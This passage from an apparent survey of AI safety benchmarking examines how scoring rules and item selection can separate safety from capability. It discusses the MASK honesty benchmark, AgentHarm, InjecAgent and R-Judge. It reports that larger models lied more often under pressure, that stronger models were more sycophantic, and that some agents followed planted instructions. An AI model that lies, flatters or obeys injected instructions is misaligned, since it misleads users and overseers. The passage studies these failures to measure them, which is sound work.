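The larger models were generally safer. Thinking made every size less safe, although the difference at 8B was not quite statistically significant. The comparison between sizes is less well controlled than the comparison between thinking modes, because the two larger models ran at lower numerical precision. A line fitted to the four sizes with thinking off would predict that a more capable model is safer, but the prediction would fail when thinking was switched on. Regressions across companies mix differences in size with differences in thinking mode, which may be one reason the correlation between capability and safety varied so much within developers.

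Experiments and comparisons across models both show that similarly capable models can differ a lot in safety. Among the phone agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 had almost the same general ability (53.0% and 52.8%), but Claude Opus 4.6 chose safely in 88.0% of the cases where it acted, compared with 31.4% for MobileAgent 3.5. Results from the two approaches also partly agree that larger or more capable models tend to be safer. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks across 41 models, and the larger Qwen3 models were mostly safer.

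Experiments that compare versions of the same model are much more trustworthy than regressions for deciding whether a safety method works, provided the researchers also measured capability and checked that the replies made sense. A funder who wants to know which problems are shrinking across the field can learn more from a regression, because experiments cover few models and mostly small ones. The experiments here that vary model size stop at 8 billion parameters, so applying their results to the leading models is guesswork. Companies choosing between finished products need to test those products directly, since a model that a safety method greatly improved may have been very unsafe to begin with.

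Outsiders can run before-and-after comparisons only if developers release the earlier versions. The developers of the open model OLMo 3 published versions from each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues found that the 7B base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of prompts. In the chat version, this rate fell to 3.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning and was 3.9% after two more stages. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after the first stage, but later training raised it to 9.8%. A separate reasoning version finished at 7.6% on SORRY-Bench and 15.3% on the second benchmark. Its training data and objectives also differed from those of the chat version, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the higher rates to reasoning alone.

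## Scoring rules and tasks that cancel out capability

Evaluators who can't compare versions of one model can still avoid adjusting scores afterwards by using a test that doesn't measure capability. Ren and colleagues recommend this kind of benchmark. A designer can exclude capability by choosing a scoring formula that cancels it out, or by judging each model against what it knows and can do.

### Calibration

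A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions that it answers with 70% confidence. The Brier score, an old measure of forecasts, compares the probabilities a model gives with the right answers. For questions with *K* options it is

Brier score = average over questions of (1/*K*) Σ (*q*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²

where *q*ₖ is the probability the model gives to option *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A simpler version scores only the model's confidence in the answer it chose, and it splits exactly into two terms:

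Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is a confidence level, and *p* is the fraction of answers at that level that are correct. The first term is the calibration error, and the second is called refinement.

Suppose model A gets 90% of its answers right and always states 80% confidence, while model B gets 60% right and always states 60%. Only B is perfectly calibrated, but A has a much better (lower) Brier score. Adding calibration error and refinement gives 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 for A and 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for B. Refinement is largest when half the answers are right and falls to zero when all are right. A model that becomes more accurate therefore usually improves its Brier score, even if it gets no better at judging its own answers.

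Root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the first term alone, which is 10 percentage points for A and zero for B. Ren and colleagues calculated how closely both measures follow accuracy, using MMLU for language models and ImageNet for vision models.

| Measure | Chat models | Base models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% | 15.2% |

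The results barely changed with other datasets or when the researchers rescaled the models' confidence. With 26 chat models, the interval around the 20.1% correlation runs from about −20% to 55%, so calibration error may still follow accuracy to some extent, but clearly much less than the Brier score does. Calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, a difference that had little to do with accuracy. The Brier score can work well for comparing calibration techniques on one model, but Ren and colleagues prefer calibration error there too.

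Dropping refinement also discards useful information, because refinement improves when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Model B has a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence doesn't help a user identify which answers to doubt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this skill separately, by taking every pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but on one of the paper's two benchmarks this skill had not, and in some of the newest models it was worse.

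### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues also tried to separate an agent's consistency from its accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

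A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that solves the same six tasks out of ten every time therefore scores 1, while an agent that solves each task in three attempts out of five scores 0.04, even though both have an accuracy of 60%.

Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in several ways.

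The formula does not completely remove the effect of accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 95% of attempts must score at least 0.81 because it has few failures to spread across tasks, and the same minimum applies to one that succeeds in only 5%. Some small models may therefore look consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. The predictability part, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, is a Brier score, so it probably rises with accuracy too. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their way of separating reliability from capability reflects subjective choices.

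### Lying and ignorance

TruthfulQA gives a false answer the same mark whether the model was mistaken or lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by finding out what a model believes and then testing whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. It defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false and wants someone else to accept as true.

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which the researchers keep 500 private to detect models trained on the public ones. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). People wrote the prompts. Some give the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal, while others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to stand by an earlier lie. The researchers avoided prompts that cite "new evidence",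 because these might change what the model believes.

The test has three steps:

1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record what it states.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally three times. For yes/no facts, ask two indirect questions as well.
3. Have another model convert each reply into a definite value, such as "above 5%", and compare the statement with the belief by program.

In one group of examples, the prompt itself supplies the facts, so the second step is unnecessary. If the neutral answers contradict each other, the model has no belief about the fact. If it avoids committing itself under pressure, the reply counts as evasion. Neither case counts as a lie. A model that believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. The honesty score is the percentage of examples on which the model did not lie.

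Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so larger models tended to know more but also lie more. No developer could present the effect of scale as a gain in honesty on this test, but the score still varies with capability. Part of the negative correlation comes from how the score treats ignorance, as five of the models show. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

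| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Honesty score | Honest share of honest and lying replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 72.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 37.0% | 18% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score of the five because it lied least, but in 73% of the examples it either had no belief or evaded the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better among replies that were clearly honest or clearly lies. That comparison gives no credit for evasion, which may be a reasonable response to pressure, so neither column is clearly the better measure.

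When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation with compute weakened but stayed negative. In a stricter version, where a model fails if it lies in any of ten attempts, leaving out those examples removed the correlation. MASK also doesn't count lies of omission, so a model can score well while withholding the truth.

### Scoring only what a model could do

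Lack of ability can also improve a model's score on AgentHarm, where, as Wang and colleagues point out, a failed harmful attempt counts as safe. If refused tasks earn nothing, the score is roughly

safety = 1 − share of harmful tasks attempted × average share completed when attempted

A weak agent that attempts 90% of the tasks and completes 20% of each scores 0.82. A strong agent that attempts 30% and completes 90% of each scores 0.73, although it refuses seven times as often. The formula is sensible for estimating how much harm each agent would do today, but much less useful for predicting what the weak agent would do if it became more skilled.

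This flaw does not seem to explain the audit's strongest adjusted result, the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model, the correlation fell only to 0.67.

An evaluator can instead score safety only where the model was able to do the task. *LPS-Bench* does this by excluding runs that fail before the agent does anything unsafe, so an agent that fails early gets no credit for avoiding harm.

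This rule can penalise unreliable agents. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 50 of 100 tasks, and 40% of its runs, safe and unsafe alike, break down near the end. The 20 safe runs that break down are excluded, while all 50 unsafe runs still count. Its safe rate is therefore 30/80, or 37.5%, instead of 50%. *LPS-Bench* states that the safe rate does not measure how reliably agents carry out tasks, but unreliability may still lower the rate and so contribute to its rise with capability.

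Leaving failed tasks out of the score creates a selection problem when models fail on different tasks. For example, a test might have 50 easy tasks, where the danger is obvious, and 50 hard ones, where it is hidden. Two agents each act safely in 90% of the easy tasks. The stronger agent can also carry out the hard tasks and acts safely in 40% of them, so its overall safe rate is 65%. The weaker agent breaks down on every hard task, so only the easy ones count and its safe rate is 90%. It looks 25 points safer, although the two agents are equally safe on the tasks both can carry out.

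Comparing the two models only on tasks that both completed would solve the problem here, since both would score 90%. With many models, however, few tasks remain that all of them completed, and those tend to be easy. Evaluators can also use tasks that require very little skill, like the choice between two tools in *PropensityBench*, or calculate how much the missing results could change the scores.

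Wang and colleagues checked how much unusable replies could affect scores on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to planted instructions. The share of usable replies ranged from 38.7% to 100% and was generally higher for more capable models (a correlation of 0.55). Llama 3.1 8B gave 116 usable replies out of 300 and resisted the attack in 31.9% of them. Its score would be 12.3% if every unusable reply counted as a successful attack and 73.7% if every one counted as safe. For GPT-4.1, with 280 usable replies, the range was 81.0% to 87.7%. The audit's conclusions about adjusted correlations held under both assumptions, but the range for Llama 3.1 8B is too wide to show how resistant it is.

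Conditional scores should also appear with the number of cases they cover. Rabanser and colleagues rate the severity of an agent's rule violations only in tasks where it broke a rule, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent with two severe violations in 100 tasks gets a severity score of 0, the worst possible, while one with 40 minor violations gets 0.75 out of 1. Their combined safety score multiplies the violation rate by the average severity weight and subtracts the result from 1, so the first agent gets 0.98 and the second 0.90. They leave this score out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

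### Always answering "unsafe"

The headline score on R-Judge, the test of judging agents' records, is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right:

F1 = 2 × correct "unsafe" verdicts / (2 × correct "unsafe" verdicts + false alarms + missed unsafe records)

Wang and colleagues used a version with 571 records, 301 of them unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe catches all 301 and raises 270 false alarms, so its F1 is 602/872, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

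Models that behave in opposite ways can also have similar F1 scores. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of them, meaning it called nearly everything unsafe, but its other published scores imply an F1 of about 0.70 too.

F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless, correlated at only 0.16. Low correlation alone is not a good reason to choose specificity as a safety score, because a program that answers "safe" every time would get a perfect result while missing every danger.

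Balanced accuracy gives both of these programs 0.5, no better than guessing, but it correlates with MMLU almost as strongly as F1 does. Telling dangerous records from harmless ones may be a skill that more capable models have, in which case any valid score for it will rise with capability. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all four counts of right and wrong verdicts, which at least shows what kind of mistakes each model makes.

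### Flat scores and valid scores

Random scores would also be unrelated to capability, but repeating the test would show that they were random because the ranking would change each time. A repeatable score that is unrelated to capability can still be misleading. For example, specificity on R-Judge gives stable rankings, but it may mostly measure how reluctant a model is to call a record unsafe.

A flat benchmark therefore needs other evidence that it measures what its name suggests, and MASK has some. After GPT-4o answered the pressure prompts, the researchers removed the pressure and asked it whether its statements were true. Its answers matched the benchmark's classifications in 83.6% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. Scores also rose when the researchers tried to make models more honest. Adding an instruction to be truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B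 and 8.8 points for the 13B version. Later research on honesty, such as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), has used the benchmark.

Evidence from a chat model may still not apply to an agent built on it. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that briefly describe a situation and ask a model to judge it or choose what to do. One such test is MACHIAVELLI, whose scores barely changed between models in the 2024 study. An agent has to pick out the relevant facts from emails, files and messages, and it can act in many ways that no questionnaire lists. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and consider it an open question how well such answers predict agents' behaviour.

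Their objection applies less directly to MASK, which measures whether the model makes false statements, not whether it says it would. But writing a press statement in one reply is very different from working unsupervised for weeks. Good results on several flat measures would also not establish that an agent is safe. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

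## Selecting test items to make a benchmark capability-flat

If a safety benchmark tracks capability, its designer might try to fix it by deleting items. The usual method, adversarial filtering, keeps the items that current models get wrong. This makes the test harder, but scores still rise with capability. To make the benchmark capability-flat, the designer would have to keep the items whose results don't depend on capability, which is much more difficult than it seems.

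### Adversarial filtering

The simplest form of adversarial filtering is to collect candidate items, run a reference model on them and discard every item the model gets right. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected this way, with a ResNet-50 as the reference model.

A more elaborate version called AFLite first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019). Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explain and test it in more detail. Its purpose is to remove items that a model can answer from accidental clues, such as a word that mostly appears in wrong answers. It works as follows:

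1. Train a model on a small part of the dataset, then set that part aside. Use the model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining items at random. Train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the answers to the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Calculate each item's predictability, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
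4. Delete the most predictable items, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their predictability is above a threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until too few items exceed the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy after training on the full dataset, the filtered dataset and a random sample the same size as the filtered one.

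| | Full dataset | Random sample | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7% | 86.0% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The filter removed many accidental clues. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so could not really do the task, scored 72.0% on the full dataset and 48.5% on the filtered one. But people also did worse on the filtered items, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may delete items that are simply easy.

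People can also do the filtering. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI benchmark by paying crowdworkers to fool a model on the same kind of task. A worker received a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to match. If the model answered correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the item, and a third settled any disagreement. The test set contains only items that fooled the model and passed this check. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model, partly on the new data, and repeated the process twice.

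### Why hard items are not flat

Filtering widened the differences between strong and weak models. The gap between the best and worst of the three models in the table was 3.9 points on the full SNLI dataset and 10.7 points on the filtered one. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered ImageNet, and the order of their eight image models changed little. The rank correlation between the results before and after filtering, calculated from their figures, is 0.86.

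Ren and colleagues found that ANLI scores correlated 81.5% with capability among chat models, and 86.1% with training compute. ImageNet-A scores correlated 97.9% with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Two of the twelve tests in their capability score, Winogrande and HellaSwag, were themselves built using adversarial filtering.

An item that one model gets wrong is usually just difficult, and stronger models later solve it. In the first round of ANLI, for example, writers had to fool BERT, so it scored 0% on that round's test set. RoBERTa, a stronger model trained on the same two older datasets, scored 47.6%, where guessing would earn 33%.

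A filtered test can look unrelated to capability for a while. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, writers had to produce items that fooled versions of RoBERTa. Trained only on older datasets, RoBERTa scored 25.4% and 22.1% on these rounds, while the weaker BERT scored 28.9% and 28.8%. A designer who measured the correlation among models of that period could have concluded that scores fell slightly as capability rose. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct in earlier models but now mostly measure overall performance.

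Attacks designed for each model gave a different result. Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes small changes to an image, step by step, to push the tested model towards a wrong answer. Resistance to it had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy. Such a test doesn't get easier for stronger models in the same way, because the attack adapts to each model. But a test with a correlation of −41.8% isn't capability-flat either, and all 63 models in the panel had been trained against attacks. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how much accuracy each model lost in becoming more robust. Ren and colleagues tested language models with jailbreaks developed on other models, so the weak negative correlations they found don't show how resistance to attacks tailored to each model would correlate with capability.

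### Bowman and Dahl's criticism

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can come first on a filtered test by making fewer mistakes than the reference model used for filtering, or just by making different ones. The test excludes the items the reference model got right, so it can't detect a new model's failures on them. Someone could exploit this by training a model on data chosen not to overlap with the reference model's training data.

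Filtering also removes items that test skills the reference model has already mastered, even if the task requires those skills. This could be a serious problem for a safety benchmark. If the reference model reliably refused requests for help poisoning someone, the filter would delete them all, and a later model that complied with every one would lose no points.

Bowman and Dahl agree that filtering was meant to solve a real problem, because models were getting nearly everything right on tests while still making obvious mistakes elsewhere. They would rather have larger, harder and more carefully checked datasets. They also see a place for competitions that measure how hard it is to find failures in each model. These competitions are closer to an attack tailored to the tested model than to a fixed set of old failures.

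### Selecting items for flatness

Selecting items for flatness would look like this:

1. Run a panel of models on every item, and get a capability score for each model from other tests.
2. Delete items that nearly every model passes or fails.
3. For each remaining item, calculate the correlation across models between passing the item and capability.
4. Keep the items whose correlation is close to zero, say between −0.1 and 0.1.
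5. Calculate the correlation between capability and the total score on the kept items, using models that played no part in the selection.

The second step matters because nearly useless items often look flat. If 25 of 26 models pass an item, it doesn't distinguish among those 25, yet its correlation with capability is within 0.1 of zero whenever the failing model is within half a standard deviation of average capability.

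Chance is a bigger problem in the fourth step. Suppose an item's true correlation with capability is 0.40. By Fisher's approximation, its measured correlation across 26 independent models will fall between −0.1 and 0.1 about 5% of the time, making the item look flat. A truly flat item will pass the same check only 37% of the time.

If most of the original items depend on capability, most of the kept ones may too. Suppose a pool has 1,000 items whose true correlation with capability is 0.40, plus 100 items that are truly flat. The selection would keep about 54 of the capability-dependent items and 37 of the flat ones. If the items have nothing else in common, the total score on these 91 items would correlate with capability at only about 0.2 in the panel used for selection, which is the figure the designer would report, but at about 0.92 in new models.

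Even perfect knowledge of each item's correlation would not solve the problem, because small correlations add up. If each of *n* items has a correlation *r* with capability and the items are otherwise independent, then

correlation of the total = *r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²)

If each item has a correlation of *r* = 0.1 with capability, the total score has a correlation with capability of 0.45 for 25 items, 0.71 for 100 and 0.90 for 400. The unrelated parts of the items largely cancel out in the total, while the small part they share accumulates. It would take about 780 independent models to distinguish a single item's correlation of 0.1 from zero with the usual 80% chance of success.

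Assuming that the items share only capability is pessimistic for a good safety test. If each of the 400 items also correlates at 0.3 with a safety trait unrelated to capability, the total correlates at 0.94 with that trait and 0.31 with capability. Selecting for flatness therefore works best when the items already measure one safety property fairly well.

A designer could make the total score flat by balancing items that rise with capability against items that fall with it, but that total may mean very little. In the 2024 study, TruthfulQA scores rose with capability while WMDP safety scores fell. A test that took half its items from each might look flat even though nearly all of them depend on what the model knows. Designers need to check how scores on individual items change with capability, as well as the total.

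Pruning also makes scores less precise. At a score of 50%, the margin of error from sampling alone is about ±3 points on a test of 1,100 items and about ±10 points on a test of 91.

### Item response theory

Schools and testing companies have long used statistical models of individual test items, known as item response theory. The common two-parameter version gives the probability that model *m* passes item *j* as

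P = σ(*a*ⱼ(θₘ − *b*ⱼ))

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula, but for whole benchmarks instead of single items. θ is the model's level on the trait the test measures, *b* is the item's difficulty, and the slope *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models above that difficulty from those below it.

Researchers have recently applied item response theory to safety benchmarks, mainly to shorten them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) looked for small sets of items that rank models almost as the full benchmark does. On AIR-Bench 2024, a ranking based on six selected items out of 5,694 had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. On the biology questions in WMDP, 78 items out of 1,273 reached 0.90.

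This method does nearly the opposite of selecting for flatness, because it favours items with high discrimination on whatever trait the benchmark measures. A shorter version of a test that tracks capability will therefore track it too. Reversing the rule to favour items with low discrimination would be no better. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that a flat curve means even some high-ability models failed the item, which may be because the item is ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct.

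To make a benchmark flat, a designer needs to separate safety from capability. Adding a term *c*ⱼCₘ to the formula, where C is a capability score from other tests, gives each item a second slope, *c*. The designer can then keep items with a large *a* and a *c* near zero, because they separate safe models from unsafe ones of the same capability.

The estimates from such a model are unreliable when there are few test-takers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used up to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They split the models in half, chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the same items again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Items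 chosen for a slope near zero would probably change in a similar way, with slopes further from zero when estimated again.

Many safety benchmarks also measure more than one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 81 AI models to 398 HarmBench items. A statistical model with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out answers much better than any single-trait model. A designer who fits one safety trait to such a benchmark could easily keep items for the wrong reason.

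### Differential item functioning

Testing companies also check items for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from two groups who are equally good at the subject have different chances of answering an item correctly. Stewart and colleagues looked for it between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by overall refusal ability and used the Mantel-Haenszel test to compare the two companies' pass rates within each band. On several items, equally strict models from different companies had different pass rates. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models by their scores on the same type of request instead of their overall scores.

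The same test could compare strong and weak models. Suppose one band contains ten strong and ten weak models with similar safety scores, and eight of the strong models but only four of the weak ones pass an item. The odds of passing are 8 to 2 for the strong models and 4 to 6 for the weak ones, so the odds ratio is 6. If other bands show the same pattern, the item probably depends on capability more than the rest of the benchmark does.

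The method can fail because it compares each item with the rest of the test. If every item depends on capability to the same degree, so does the overall score used for matching, and the method will flag nothing. Desai and colleagues found signs that this could happen with ethics benchmarks. A single trait predicted models' answers to ethics and capability items almost as well as two separate traits did. Using two traits improved prediction by only 0.012, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no more than the gain for pairs of capability benchmarks. For refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, the gain was 0.062. Pruning an ethics test for flatness might therefore leave very few items.

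Panels of language models are also much smaller than the groups of test-takers in school testing. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which examined 42,176 items from American state exams, excluded any item with fewer than 100 test-takers in either group. The average was over 1,300 test-takers per group.

A set of items that is flat in one language may not be flat in another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English items with their translations and found that 31.8% of MMLU items on average functioned significantly differently, as did 48.3% of items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. In Swahili, the figure for MMLU was 69%.

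### What the deleted items measured

Selecting items for flatness removes those on which capability prevents harm. Suppose a test for agents has 60 obviously harmful requests and 40 tasks with a hidden danger. A weak and a strong agent both handle 57 of the obvious requests safely, but the weak agent notices 8 of the hidden dangers and the strong one 32. On the full test they score 65% and 89%. If only the obvious requests are kept, both score 95%, although the weak agent fails about three times as many items on the full test. If developers' safety work had taught their stronger models to notice hidden dangers, removing those tasks would also remove the evidence of that work.

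Selecting for flatness also removes items on which more capable models do worse. These can be the most important items for researchers studying which problems will grow. A sycophancy test pruned for flatness in 2024 would have lost many of the questions on which stronger models agreed with users more often.

Designers can avoid both losses by keeping the full benchmark and reporting a separate score for the flat items. Readers could then see how much of a difference between two models remains on items where scores don't depend on capability, and how much the other items contribute to it.

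No safety benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to have selected its items for flatness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for example, accounts for capability outside the test, by reporting how much capability each fine-tuned model has lost and flagging any model that has fallen more than five percentage points below its base model. Desai and colleagues have published their item-level results, so other researchers could try the method without rerunning the tests. Those results cover only 53 models from 31 families, so the researchers would still have to rely heavily on the check with held-out models.
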